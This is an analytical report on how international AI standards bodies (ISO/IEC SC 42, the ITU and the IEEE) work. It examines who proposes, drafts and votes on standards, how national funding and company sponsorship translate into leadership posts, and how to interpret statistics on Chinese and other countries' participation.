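# How state subsidies, delegation strategies and company sponsorship shape international AI standards committees

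## How the committees that write AI standards work

International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents in which experts from different countries set common vocabulary, methods and requirements for AI systems. Some define terms such as "bias". Others describe how to test whether a neural network still performs well when its inputs change, or what a company must have in place before an auditor will certify it. Three bodies do much of this work: a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

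Standards organisations usually don't pay the experts who write the standards. Most experts are paid by their employers, some are paid by governments, and a few cover their own expenses. Some governments, most visibly in China, also pay rewards when a standard developed under local leadership is published. Whether this money determines which AI safety topics advance depends on who can propose a standard, who drafts it and who can block it.

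### Why a voluntary standard can bind

Standards are voluntary when a committee publishes them, but they can become binding once policymakers refer to them in regulation, as Fort points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Standards bodies plan for this. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a standard for assessing how AI systems affect people, carries a notice reminding reviewers that national regulations might one day refer to the text.

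The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives international standards a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note at the start of their joint rulebook, the Directives. A government that writes technical rules for products must base them on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or unsuitable for its purpose. A committee's text can therefore end up in the law of countries that sent no delegates. Procurement works more simply. Once a ministry or a large company writes a standard into its tender, suppliers must comply or lose the sale.

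AI standards can constrain developers even when no law mentions them, and certification is the clearest current example. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A developer can hire a certification body to audit it against those requirements, and a customer can refuse to buy without the certificate. In July 2025 a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, added requirements for the auditors. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it also serves the accreditation bodies that assess those auditors. The same committee wrote both the standard that auditors apply to developers and the one that accreditors apply to auditors.

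The European Union may give AI standards legal force. Its AI Act relies on standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint AI committee cooperates with the ISO and IEC committee. The two committees plan a joint ballot on one series of documents about functional safety, the safety of equipment that depends on AI to work correctly.

### Who belongs, and who may vote

The members of ISO and the IEC are countries, each represented by one national body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) for China. ISO and the IEC share a technical committee on information technology, JTC 1, which brings together 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). Its subcommittee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short.

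A country can join SC 42 as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observing member (O-member), which may attend and comment. Companies cannot join, but their engineers can take part through their country's mirror committee, the national group that decides the country's positions and nominates its experts.

International associations can also take part as "liaisons". Those in category A may propose new standards and appoint experts, but they cannot vote. ISO's list of SC 42's category A liaisons includes the ITU, the IEEE, Consumers International and MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has brought SC 42 a project that is now in its programme.

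| | ISO and IEC (SC 42) | ITU | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries, each through one national body | States; companies join for a fee | Individuals or companies, depending on the project |
| Who proposes | National bodies, the secretariat, other committees, category A liaisons, ISO and IEC management | Members, in documents they submit to a study group | Anyone who finds an IEEE standards committee to sponsor the project |
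| Who drafts | Experts whom national bodies and liaisons appoint | Editors, under the person who leads the topic | A working group of individuals or of company representatives |
| Who votes | National bodies, one vote per country | Members seek consensus; states have the last word where a text touches regulation | The individuals or companies that join the ballot |

The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A company that has paid to join its standards arm can submit documents in its own name, so ITU records reveal more about companies' involvement than ISO ballots, which list only countries. The ITU calls any such document a contribution, whether it is a full draft or a comment. Study groups divide their work into "Questions", each led by a rapporteur. When a group takes up a new work item, the ITU lists the organisations backing it as supporting members.

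In the foreword to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), Seizo Onoe, who directs the standardisation bureau, promises that every participant has a voice and that each step is decided by consensus. Fort reports a more critical view, that loose procedures have let in weak or politically motivated proposals and that several important participants, including some large American companies, have left. Both accounts can be true, since the remaining participants can still reach consensus after others have left.

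Several ITU study groups handle AI. At its assembly in New Delhi in October 2024, the ITU merged Study Group 9, on cable television, and Study Group 16, on multimedia, into a new Study Group 21, which took over work on AI in multimedia. Study Group 13 deals with AI in networks, Study Group 17 with security, and Study Group 20 with connected devices and smart cities. Anyone counting ITU proposals on AI has to search all four groups and combine Study Group 21's records with those of the two groups it replaced.

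The IEEE is a professional association of engineers. Some of its projects admit individuals and others admit companies, which matters for tracing sponsors. The IEEE Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee runs many of the AI projects, while the society's software and systems engineering committee sponsored the standard on algorithmic bias. Fort does not consider the IEEE truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants come from the United States, and regards SC 42 as the most active and best established of the AI standards committees.

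### SC 42 and its groups

JTC 1 created SC 42 in 2017, at a plenary in Vladivostok, and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as its chair. ANSI took on the secretariat, the office that manages the committee's documents, meetings and ballots. The committee first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018.

The new committee's programme had excluded "societal concerns". At the Beijing meeting, members passed a resolution asking ISO to lift the exclusion, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ISO's technical management board, which oversees all ISO committees, agreed, and ISO and the IEC finished ratifying SC 42 that May. The committee's later projects on ethics would have been hard to start under the exclusion.

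SC 42 began with one working group and three study groups, and had its present five working groups within a year:

- WG 1 writes foundational standards, such as those on terminology and management systems.
- WG 2 covers data. It began as a group on "big data", and SC 42 widened its scope in April 2020.
- WG 3 covers trustworthiness.
- WG 4 collects use cases and writes guidance on applications.
- WG 5 deals with computational approaches, including the performance and efficiency of models.

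Six joint working groups cover subjects shared with other committees: the testing of AI systems, health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment and finance. A seventh, on the governance of AI, finished its one standard and disbanded in April 2022. ISO places the health group under its health informatics committee, but ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reports that it administers the group itself, so a count of posts will differ slightly depending on which record one uses.

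Trustworthiness standards concern whether people can rely on an AI system. WG 3 began in October 2018 with three technical reports: an overview of trustworthiness, one on bias, and one on the robustness of neural networks. At the same meeting, the committee took up a German proposal on risk. Work on ethics and societal concerns followed in 2019, and work on functional safety in 2020. The group has since produced a document on explainability, which covers methods for making a model's outputs understandable to the people they affect. SC 42 has also voted on projects on controllability, transparency and human oversight.

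But safety topics have spread beyond WG 3. WG 1 produced both the management system standard and the impact assessment standard, and the joint groups now handle testing and functional safety. A study of WG 3's leadership alone would miss some of the committee's most important documents.

### One standard from idea to publication

The impact assessment standard, ISO/IEC 42005, is a good one to follow through the committee process. It gives organisations guidance on how and when to assess the ways an AI system may affect individuals and societies. SC 42 developed it under older rules. ISO (2026) announced in May that a single rulebook for ISO and the IEC would replace these on 5 October 2026. The main stages have kept their names, but some deadlines and job titles have changed.

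In April 2022, SC 42's ninth plenary agreed to launch a ballot on a new work item proposal for AI system impact assessment. Under the Directives, the proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline. This lets the proposer influence the text and the choice of leader before anyone votes. The chair and secretariat check the proposal form and may add comments and recommendations that voters see. The chair can also shorten the ballot from twelve weeks to eight after consulting the others involved.

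A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, and in a committee the size of SC 42, at least five of the P-members that voted yes must also commit experts to the work. This is the first point where money plainly matters, because a proposal fails if too few members can afford to staff it, even if most countries support it.

Objections at a plenary do not necessarily prevent a proposal from going to ballot. At Versailles in October 2024, WG 3 recommended a ballot on a specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems, with an Indian expert already named as project editor. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records objections from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstentions, but the committee still requested the ballot.

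WG 1 wrote the working draft of 42005. Experts in a working group act in a personal capacity and decide by consensus, so a large delegation gets no extra votes, but it does have more people to speak and more hours for drafting. The convenor leads the working group, while a project editor is responsible for the text of one standard and proposes how to resolve comments on it. The project editor for 42005 was Peter Deussen of Germany, whom SC 42 reappointed at Versailles. The current Directives split the job between a project leader, who manages the work, and an optional project editor, who is responsible for the document.

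An editor's formal role is only to carry out the group's instructions. But editors also have informal power, because they have to turn a page of conflicting comments into one sentence, and the other experts will probably contest only a few of the choices they make. This power is hard to measure, which is one reason researchers count editorships instead.

Once the working group agrees on a draft, the committee manager, who heads the secretariat's work, sends it to all P-members and O-members as a committee draft. They have at least eight weeks to comment. The manager then compiles the comments and, with the chair and project leader, proposes discussing the draft at a meeting, revising it or moving it to the next stage. If they propose revising it or moving on, any two P-members can force a discussion at a meeting.

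The chair has the widest discretion in the process at this point. The chair judges whether there is consensus, which means the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, not unanimity. The committee's leadership also decides, case by case, which interests those are. ISO and IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto, though the losing side can appeal. The chair can also skip the committee draft, normally at the suggestion of the convenor or project leader.

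At the enquiry draft stage, the vote opens to every national body in ISO and the IEC, including those that never joined SC 42, and lasts twelve weeks. A negative vote counts only if it includes technical comments. The working group goes through the comments, and the chair chooses the next step with the committee manager, the project leader or convenor, and the central office in Geneva. A draft that passed and needs no technical change can go straight to publication. Otherwise, the chair can send it to a final vote or back for another round.

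ISO/IEC circulated a final draft of 42005 dated 26 January 2025. At this stage national bodies have six weeks to vote and nobody can make technical changes, so a country that wants different wording has to take part much earlier. The standard came out in May 2025, about three years after the plenary that launched it.

Under the current rules, the central office cancels any project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though a project for a full international standard can get one extension of up to a year. A project can now be cancelled because an employer moved its leader to other work and no replacement came in time.

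The secretariat nominates the chair, and JTC 1 approves the choice. The committee appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms, and each convenor's national body must confirm the appointment. Chairs, convenors, project leaders and editors must all set aside their national position while in post, though this duty does not change who pays their salaries.

### From money to text

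Fort observes that ISO and the IEC respond to their members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda. Influence over AI standards therefore has to come from outside the two organizations and pass through several steps before it reaches the text of a standard.

ISO/IEC count travel and experts' time as part of the total cost of making a standard, and someone has to pay for both. Funding makes a difference only if it brings in experts who would otherwise not have taken part, or keeps them involved for longer, so a grant to a company that already sends ten engineers may change nothing.

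For a sponsor to influence a standard, the experts who attend must also gain posts. Regular participants become known, and a proposer can nominate its own project leader, but committees also appoint people from countries that send few experts. Who chairs the committee, convenes the working group or edits the draft must then affect whether an AI safety subject gets onto the programme. The five-expert rule and the ballot make this harder. Finally, the sponsor must influence the text. Even if it wins a project, other countries can use their comments to get everything it wanted removed from the draft.

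Researchers can trace funding through budgets and subsidy notices, attendance through registers and meeting lists, appointments to posts through resolutions, and topics through work programmes. To find out who changed the wording of a standard, they need to read successive drafts alongside the comments on them, but working groups circulate most of these documents only among their own members.

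## Counting who takes part in and leads the ISO/IEC committee on AI

ISO does not publish figures on which countries' experts write its standards. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study the US Congress ordered on China's role in standards bodies, found only partial information. Some subcommittees name their editors, and others give no information by country. Exovera belongs to an American defence contractor, but other researchers can check most of the study's counts against committee papers.

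SC 42 names its convenors and editors in several places. Each September the committee sends its parent, JTC 1, a business plan with membership and project totals and a table of officers. At its plenaries, usually held twice a year, it passes resolutions that appoint people by name and country. National bodies post some of these papers for their own experts. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), for example, has put the resolutions from the October 2024 plenary in Versailles on its website, along with lists of the Indian experts in each working group.

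Information on votes and proposers is harder to find. The resolutions name countries that objected or abstained at a plenary, but ISO shares most ballot results only with its members. ISO (2026) publishes a monthly list of new work items with each proposal's title, committee, stage and dates, but the entries name a contact rather than a proposer or editor. In the February 2026 list, two proposals on biometric data have a contact at ANSI, apparently because ANSI manages the committee responsible for them. Counting proposals by the contact's email address could therefore credit the United States with other countries' proposals.

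### Building the record

The best unit to count is the post. Each row should record one appointment, with the group or document, the person, the national body, the date and the appointing resolution. A researcher can then count posts, people or documents as needed, and see when someone has left.

Names need checking by hand because the same person can appear under different names. The convenor of the testing group is listed as Adam Smith in the officer table and Adam Leon Smith in the resolutions, and the Versailles resolutions spell what is probably one Canadian's name in two ways. Project numbers also change. At Versailles, SC 42 renewed the editors of documents 29119-11 and 17847 and moved both documents into a new series as 42119-2 and 42119-3, so counting project numbers across years would count these projects twice. Dates can mislead too, since the pages of the 2025 business plan still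 carry a date from September 2024.

The country listed beside a person's name is that of the national body that nominated them. It may differ from their nationality and their employer's home country, so it can't be reliably inferred from a surname.

### Membership

The number of member countries in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has more than doubled since the committee's first year. The committee listed 36 in March 2019, and ISO's page for it listed 47 in December 2020. In its 2025 business plan, the committee reports 75.

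| | P-members | O-members | Standards published | Projects active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| September 2024 | 40 or 45 | 25 | 32 | 44 |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 40 | 61 |

The 2024 row has two values because the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists 40 P-members in one place and 45 in another. The committee's leaders seem to have used 40 when they reported in 2025 that the number of member countries had grown by about 15%. An increase from 65 countries (40 P-members plus 25 others) to 75 is 15%, while an increase from 70 to 75 is only 7%. If 45 was correct, the committee grew about half as fast as it reported.

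The reported total of 61 projects also looks doubtful. SC 42 had 44 active projects in September 2024, added 17 over the next year and published eight, which should leave 53, or fewer if it cancelled any. Since 61 is exactly 44 plus 17, the committee may have forgotten to subtract the eight it published, or it may have counted differently in the two years. A researcher calculating shares of projects would do better to count them one by one.

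The committee also reports more than 800 experts and about 250 people at each plenary, half of them online. It gave the same rounded figures in 2024, and membership has grown since then, so the figures are of little use for judging whether participation is rising.

Not all registered experts are active. In BIS's *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, officials noted who had answered their messages. Of the first four Indians registered in WG 1, one was still responding, two had stopped responding and one had asked to leave. In what seems to be a later version, BIS recorded that one of the two who had stopped responding had offered to help on another project. It also planned to remove someone who had changed employer. A national body that never removes inactive experts from its list will appear to have a larger delegation than it does.

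SC 42 refers readers to ISO's website for its 2026 membership, and the list there changes as countries join and leave. The December 2020 figures survive only because a university library archived the page. Researchers who want to track membership over time should save a copy of the list each time they check it.

### Convenors

In most of SC 42's joint working groups (JWGs), the partner committee appoints a convenor alongside SC 42's own. The 2025 officer table gives this picture of the 11 active groups:

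| Group | Subject | SC 42's own convenor | Partner's convenor, if listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Ireland | |
| WG 2 | Data | United States | |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland | |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan | |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China | |
| JWG 2 | Testing | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| JWG 3 | Health informatics | Japan | |
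| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Italy | |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | France | South Africa |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment | Switzerland | Australia |
| JWG 7 | Finance | Ireland | United States |

Ireland holds three of the 11 posts that SC 42 fills itself. Japan has two, and China, France, Italy, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States have one each.

The American share of SC 42's leadership depends heavily on which posts are counted, so accurate figures from the same table can give opposite impressions of who runs the committee. The United States has one of SC 42's own 11 convenors, or 9%. The full officer table also includes the chair, the committee manager, two group secretaries and the partners' convenors, for a total of 19 posts. Americans hold four of these, or 21%, including the chair, who has the widest discretion over drafts.

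Ireland's position is surprising because it leads so little elsewhere. It held six convenorships and no secretariats in all of ISO in 2023, according to ISO. A small country can evidently win several important posts in one committee, including the one for trustworthiness, without a large presence across the organisation.

Convenor posts also tend to stay with the same country. In the list of past and present officers kept by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), four of the five working groups have each had convenors from only one country. The exception is WG 1, which passed from Canada to Ireland at the start of 2025. When the convenors of WG 4 and WG 5 stepped down, the groups' secretaries, one Japanese and one Chinese, replaced them. The Irish secretary of WG 3 now also convenes the finance group. A secretary whose work is paid for by a sponsor may therefore later become a convenor.

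These posts should change little in 2026. At Versailles, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 appointed the convenors of WG 1, WG 3, WG 4 and JWG 2 for terms running through 2027. To confirm the other seven, a researcher would need the resolutions from the plenaries SC 42 had scheduled for April and October 2026.

### Editors: a worked example

The Versailles plenary renewed 27 editor posts, held by 25 people because one British and one American expert had two each. SC 42 had passed similar renewals in October 2019 and October 2020, so the three lists can be compared directly.

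| Editor's country | October 2019 | October 2020 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| United States | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Others | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 27 |

The four others in 2024 were Australia, Austria, France and Sweden, with one post each.

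China's share changed little, from 8% in 2019 to 9% in 2020 and 7% in 2024. Japan and South Korea made the clearest gains, from one post between them in 2020 to seven in 2024. The renewal lists show no sign that Chinese funding was buying editorships in SC 42 over these years.

SC 42 had 44 active projects in September 2024, and the list of 27 renewals covers only about half of them. Three of the renewals were for preliminary items, which are ideas that members have not yet approved as projects, and at least two were for documents that SC 42 had already published.

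The missing half particularly affects China's count. WG 5, which China convenes, was then working on the efficiency of model training and on lightweight AI systems, and neither project is on the list. Chinese experts were plausibly editing them, given their past role in the group. The two Chinese posts that are on the list were for a specification on controllability and a standard on knowledge engineering, both of which SC 42 had already listed as published a month earlier. Excluding those posts reduces China's count to zero.

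Renewals are also a poor guide to who is joining. At the same plenary, SC 42 named or supported eight editors for new work, several of them over objections. Six of the eight were for projects that still had to pass a ballot. Three editors were from India, two from South Korea, and one each from China, Japan and the United States. None came from Europe, although Europeans held 11 of the 27 renewed posts.

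Across the two lists, India, Japan and South Korea have five posts each, Germany and the United Kingdom have four each, and China and the United States have three each, so a study of Chinese influence alone would miss India's rise.

### Three Chinese figures that do not make a trend

Exovera found in 2022 that five of SC 42's 32 documents in progress had a Chinese editor. In 2024, China had two of 27 renewed posts. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (November 2026) quoted China's market regulator on its achievements. Because these figures measure different things, they don't show that China lost ground and then surged.

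The first two counts come from different samples. Exovera counted every unfinished document with at least one Chinese editor, including one that a Chinese and an American edited together. The Versailles list includes renewed posts and omits about half of the programme. Editors normally drop off a list of active projects once the standard is finished, so a country that completes its work can appear to be reducing its involvement.

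Even if the samples matched, the gap would be weak evidence. Chinese editors held five of 32 posts (16%) in the earlier list and two of 27 (7%) in the later one. If China's true share had stayed at 16% and each renewed post were an independent random draw, a list of 27 would include two or fewer Chinese editors about 18% of the time. Appointments are not random draws, but the calculation is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from so few posts.

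The 2026 statement covers a much wider field. The Chinese press account, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), separates two groups of standards that the English headline combines. China "leads" 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness. For another 49, on particular industries, officials "coordinate and promote" the work of 15 technical bodies. Both groups span ISO and the IEC as a whole. Most of the industry examples, which include smart cities, predictive maintenance in factories and water management, belong to other committees.

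The two reports also use the number 78 differently. Xinhua uses it for the total number of international standards (29 plus 49), while 付 uses it only for the Chinese national standards being translated into 12 languages.

"Lead" has no fixed meaning either. A senior official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute said China led ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard on data quality, which fits with Exovera's identification of a Chinese editor on that project in 2022. But Exovera, drawing partly on a white paper from the same institute, also credited China with leading the 20547 series on big data. In March 2019, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 named an American as editor of part 1 of that series and an Irish expert as editor of part 3. China may still have led in another sense, by proposing the work or writing much of the text.

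Exovera found that Chinese official documents measure success by numbers, such as posts held and international standards led, which gives officials a reason to count generously. The regulator's figure could still be correct on a broad definition of leadership. But dividing the 29 foundational standards by the 101 projects that SC 42 had published or had under way in 2025 would not show that China leads 29% of the committee's work, because the 29 may include standards from other committees and the two figures are a year apart. If the regulator published the 29 document numbers, anyone could check them against SC 42's resolutions in an afternoon.

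### The trend across ISO

China's share of leadership posts has grown across ISO as a whole. Exovera found that China held 51 secretariats of technical committees and subcommittees in December 2012 and 76 in July 2022, while the United States fell from 119 to 92. The total rose only from 726 to 759, so China's share rose from 7% to 10% and the American share fell from 16% to 12%. Convenorships changed more, with China rising from 75 at the end of 2012 to 226 at the end of 2021 and the United States falling from 534 to 421.

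The measured trend depends on the starting year. China had 79 secretariats at the end of 2019 and 66 a year later, so a series starting in 2019 could show a slight decline in Chinese secretariats by 2022.

The American decline seems to have stopped. ISO recorded 92 American secretariats and 415 American convenorships in 2022, and 93 and 416 in 2023. Comparisons of China with the United States leave out Germany, which had 133 secretariats in 2023, 40 more than the United States. China and Germany have since added to their totals. ISO gave Germany the secretariat of a new joint committee on digital product passports in January 2026 (ISO, 2026), and 付 reports that China runs a new ISO committee on innovative logistics.

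ISO-wide figures are poor evidence of who leads on AI, because SC 42 has not followed the wider pattern. China led one of its six main groups in March 2019, the study group that became WG 5, and one of 11 in 2025. Timing is the most likely explanation. New committees have posts to fill, and China has won leadership posts where it proposed the committee itself. It proposed JTC 1's working group on smart cities, where Exovera found that Chinese experts had held every leadership post since the group began. In SC 42, the Americans held the chair and the secretariat from the start, and most convenorships have stayed with the countries that first held them.

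### What developing-country membership amounts to

SC 42 reports that a third of its member countries are developing nations, which would be about 25 of the 75. It doesn't name them or define "developing nation" in its business plan, and the answer changes noticeably if China counts as one.

Membership has broadened. The March 2019 list has seven countries that most definitions would include: China and India as participating members (P-members), and Argentina, Kenya, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa only as observers (O-members). Together they made up 19% of the total.

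Attendance is harder to test, because SC 42 gives no breakdown of its 250 plenary participants. A rough comparison is possible with its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, whose *4 – 8 May 2026, São Paulo, Brazil* (2026) lists 26 countries as attending. Six of them (23%) are Brazil, China, India, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, and including Saudi Arabia raises the share to 27%. SC 42's figure could be higher or lower, because JTC 1 has its own membership and a meeting in Brazil is easier for South Americans to reach. The list also doesn't show how many people each country sent.

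The gap is much larger in leadership posts. China is the only developing country with a convenor among SC 42's own 11. South Africa's convenor in the language group came from the partner committee. India and China each had two of the 27 editor posts renewed at Versailles, or 15% together. The eight new editors included three Indians and one Chinese expert. No other developing country had an editor on either list, though an expert from the Philippines helped to draft the plenary's resolutions. There is a similar gap across ISO as a whole. In 2023 Kenya had one secretariat and two convenorships, while Germany had 133 and 367.

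So roughly two dozen developing countries belong to SC 42 but don't lead a group or edit a document on any of these lists. The P-members among them can still vote for a new project, but they can help it meet the five-expert rule only if someone pays for an expert's time.

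## Counting proposals and leadership posts at the ITU

The ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, publishes far more than ISO does about who proposes standards and who leads the work. Exovera used these records to find that Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 53% of the contributions study groups received in 2021, up from 29% in 2012. Members can submit as many documents as they like, but each study group has only one chair, and China chaired only one of the 11 groups in the period that began in 2022.

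### What the ITU publishes and what it removes

ITU-T puts four kinds of record online. Its membership lists arrange companies, universities and other organisations by country. It gives the title, source and date of each contribution, but only members can open the text. The entry for each work item names the editors and sometimes the supporting members. Recommendations, the ITU's finished standards, are the only documents that everyone can read in full.

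ITU-T removes the names of editors and supporting members when it publishes a Recommendation. To find out who wrote one, researchers have to trace it back to its entry in the work programme, as Exovera's analysts did by hand. Researchers would also need the contributions and meeting papers, which only members can read, to find out whose wording survived.

The ITU sometimes publishes information from restricted files elsewhere, so it's worth checking its circulars. The public page for ITU's *Appointed Chairs and Vice-Chairs in the Telecommunication Standardization Sector (2025-2028)* (2024) gives only a title, a date and a list of languages, and users need a member's account to open the document itself. Two weeks later, the standardisation bureau listed the same people's names and affiliations in an annex to ITU's *TSB Circular 1* (2024).

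Exovera recommended that the United States give standards bodies extra funding only if they publish data about authors. There is little sign of progress toward this. According to the circular, the ITU's 2024 standards assembly deleted a resolution on "acknowledging the active involvement of the membership" in producing ITU-T documents. Members may have considered the resolution fulfilled, so the deletion alone doesn't show that the ITU will credit authors less.

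### Who did the counting

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) commissioned Exovera's study. SOS International, the defence contractor that owns Exovera, also does intelligence work, so it may benefit when the US government sees China as a threat. But most of the ITU counts come from public pages, and Exovera offered several of its datasets on request. It also reported findings that make China look less powerful, including China's low level of leadership on AI in ISO.

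For *The geopolitics of digital standards*, published by DiploFoundation, Teleanu (2021) compiled statistics on China's role in several standards bodies and interviewed 27 experts, though no Chinese participant agreed to an interview. Teleanu found that Chinese organisations were drafting more proposals and leading more groups than before 2000, but left open whether they dominated the standards bodies.

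### Members

China had 16 members across the whole ITU in December 2012 and 106 in July 2022, while the United States went from 114 to 118. Exovera took these figures from membership lists on old copies of the ITU's website in the Internet Archive, which saved the lists at irregular intervals and saved neither country's in 2018. *China's Evolution in International Standardization* (Gong and Zhang, 2025), a set of background slides for the World Bank, gives nearly the same figures for China. Gong and Zhang probably took them from Exovera, which they credit for a chart on the same slide, so the slides are not independent confirmation.

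In ITU-T alone, China had overtaken the United States by July 2022, with 95 members to 83. Most of its recent growth came from the cheaper types of membership:

| ITU-T members, excluding government bodies | China, 2019 | China, July 2022 | United States, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector members (full fee) | 20 | 26 | 29 |
| Associates | 12 | 31 | 39 |
| Academic members | 13 | 37 | 11 |
| Total | 45 | 94 | 79 |

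Of the 49 members that China added, only six were sector members. The other 43 (88%) were associates or academic institutions, which pay less than sector members and have slightly less autonomy. They also have less say over who leads study groups. When the bureau sought candidates to chair the groups from 2025, it invited nominations from states and sector members, according to ITU's *Candidates for Chairs and Vice-Chairs*.

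According to the same ITU page, the bureau posts each candidate's CV and "resource commitments". These commitments are worth collecting when tracing money, because they may show what a candidate's backers have promised to provide.

National totals also depend on how subsidiaries are classified. The ITU assigns a company to the country where it has its headquarters, but counts some subsidiaries separately. It counts Futurewei, a Huawei subsidiary based in the United States, as American. Nokia USA, whose parent company is Finnish, is listed on 60 contributions to one Question on optical networks, for which Exovera counted 134 American contributions. Counting by parent company could therefore cut the American figure by almost half.

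### Contributions

The Chinese share of contributions to study groups rose unevenly until 2017 and then every year:

| | 2012 | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a Chinese sponsor | 29% | 36% | 34% | 40% | 45% | 53% |

The American share stayed at around 10% throughout.

China's share rose partly because other members submitted less. Chinese organisations sponsored 448 contributions in 2012 and 1,055 in 2021. Dividing these counts by China's share of all contributions in each year gives totals of about 1,560 and 1,980, so contributions with no Chinese sponsor fell from about 1,110 to 920, or 17%. If they had stayed at 1,110, China's share in 2021 would have been 49%. Teleanu also observed that some traditional participants had reduced their involvement in important standards bodies as Asian companies became more active.

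A document with one Chinese and three Korean sponsors counts as Chinese in these figures. It would also count as Korean if Korea's share were calculated the same way, so the national shares could add up to more than 100%.

Counting proposals is also imprecise, since a one-page comment counts as much as a complete draft standard. Exovera cites reports that Chinese authorities encouraged members to split their submissions, which would raise the count without adding content. It also cites reports that other experts complained of weak proposals.

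China's share of submissions varied widely by subject. In 2021 it was 80% in Study Group 16, on multimedia, and 64% in Study Group 15, on transport networks, but zero in Study Group 3, on economic and policy issues. Among the groups that handle AI, China's share in security and in connected devices has been within about ten percentage points of its average in recent years, and its share in future networks was two points above that average. Chinese submissions were most concentrated in multimedia, which is now part of Study Group 21.

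### The same 646 work items as 23% or 65%

Exovera examined 2,766 ITU-T work items from 2017 to 2022 and found Chinese supporting members on 646 of them. That is 23% of the total. But 1,774 items listed no supporting member at all, and China was on 65% of the 992 that did. Both percentages are correct, and they suit different questions:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of ITU-T's work has a recorded Chinese supporter? | 646 ÷ 2,766 | 23% |
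| Where the ITU lists supporters, how often is one of them Chinese? | 646 ÷ 992 | 65% |
| How high could the true share be if every blank item had an unrecorded Chinese supporter? | (646 + 1,774) ÷ 2,766 | 87% |

The first result is a minimum, because some items with a blank field may have had Chinese backers. The 65% would hold for all of ITU-T only if the blank items resembled the others, and they may not. Some study groups may fill in the field more often than others, and a company that needs proof of its role to claim a reward at home has more reason to make sure its name appears.

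A researcher could narrow the range by sampling. Suppose they checked the editors and contributions of 100 randomly chosen blank items and found that 30 had Chinese backing. Applying 30% to all 1,774 blanks would add about 532 items, for an overall share of 43%. With a sample of that size, the true share would probably lie between 37% and 48%, compared with 23% to 87% without sampling.

The choice of denominator also affects the trend. Exovera estimated that the chance that a new item had a Chinese supporter rose from 60% in January 2017 to 78% in January 2022. Percentages that high are possible only if Exovera left out the blank items, so they don't show that China backs three-quarters of ITU-T's work.

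Eight organisations each supported more than 100 items. Seven were Chinese: Huawei (274), China Unicom (248), China Telecom (204), China Mobile and ZTE (189 each), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (131), and the telecoms equipment group CICT (109). The eighth was ETRI, a South Korean research institute, with 185. The seven Chinese totals add up to 1,344, more than twice the 646 items with any Chinese supporter, so Chinese organisations must often have backed the same items. Adding up company totals would greatly exaggerate the number of standards they supported.

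ITU-T formally rejected only two of the 2,766 items, so Exovera argues that supporting more items means getting more standards approved. However, items that were not rejected were not necessarily approved, because study groups can also discontinue an item or carry it into the next period.

### Open-ended and scarce posts

Exovera's most useful idea is to separate roles that anyone can take from those that countries must compete for. An item can have any number of editors and supporting members, so adding a Chinese editor takes nothing from anyone else. A study group has one chair, so one country's gain is another's loss. China's numbers are highest where there is no limit:

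| Role | Places available | Chinese presence |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor of a contribution | No limit | 53% of contributions in 2021 |
| Supporting member | No limit | 65% of the items that list any, 2017–2022 |
| Rapporteur or associate rapporteur | Often more than one per Question | On 56 of 81 Questions (69%), 2017–2021 |
| Vice-chair | Five or more per study group | About one per group from 2022 |
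| Study group chair | One per group | Two of 11 in 2017–2021, one of 11 from 2022 |

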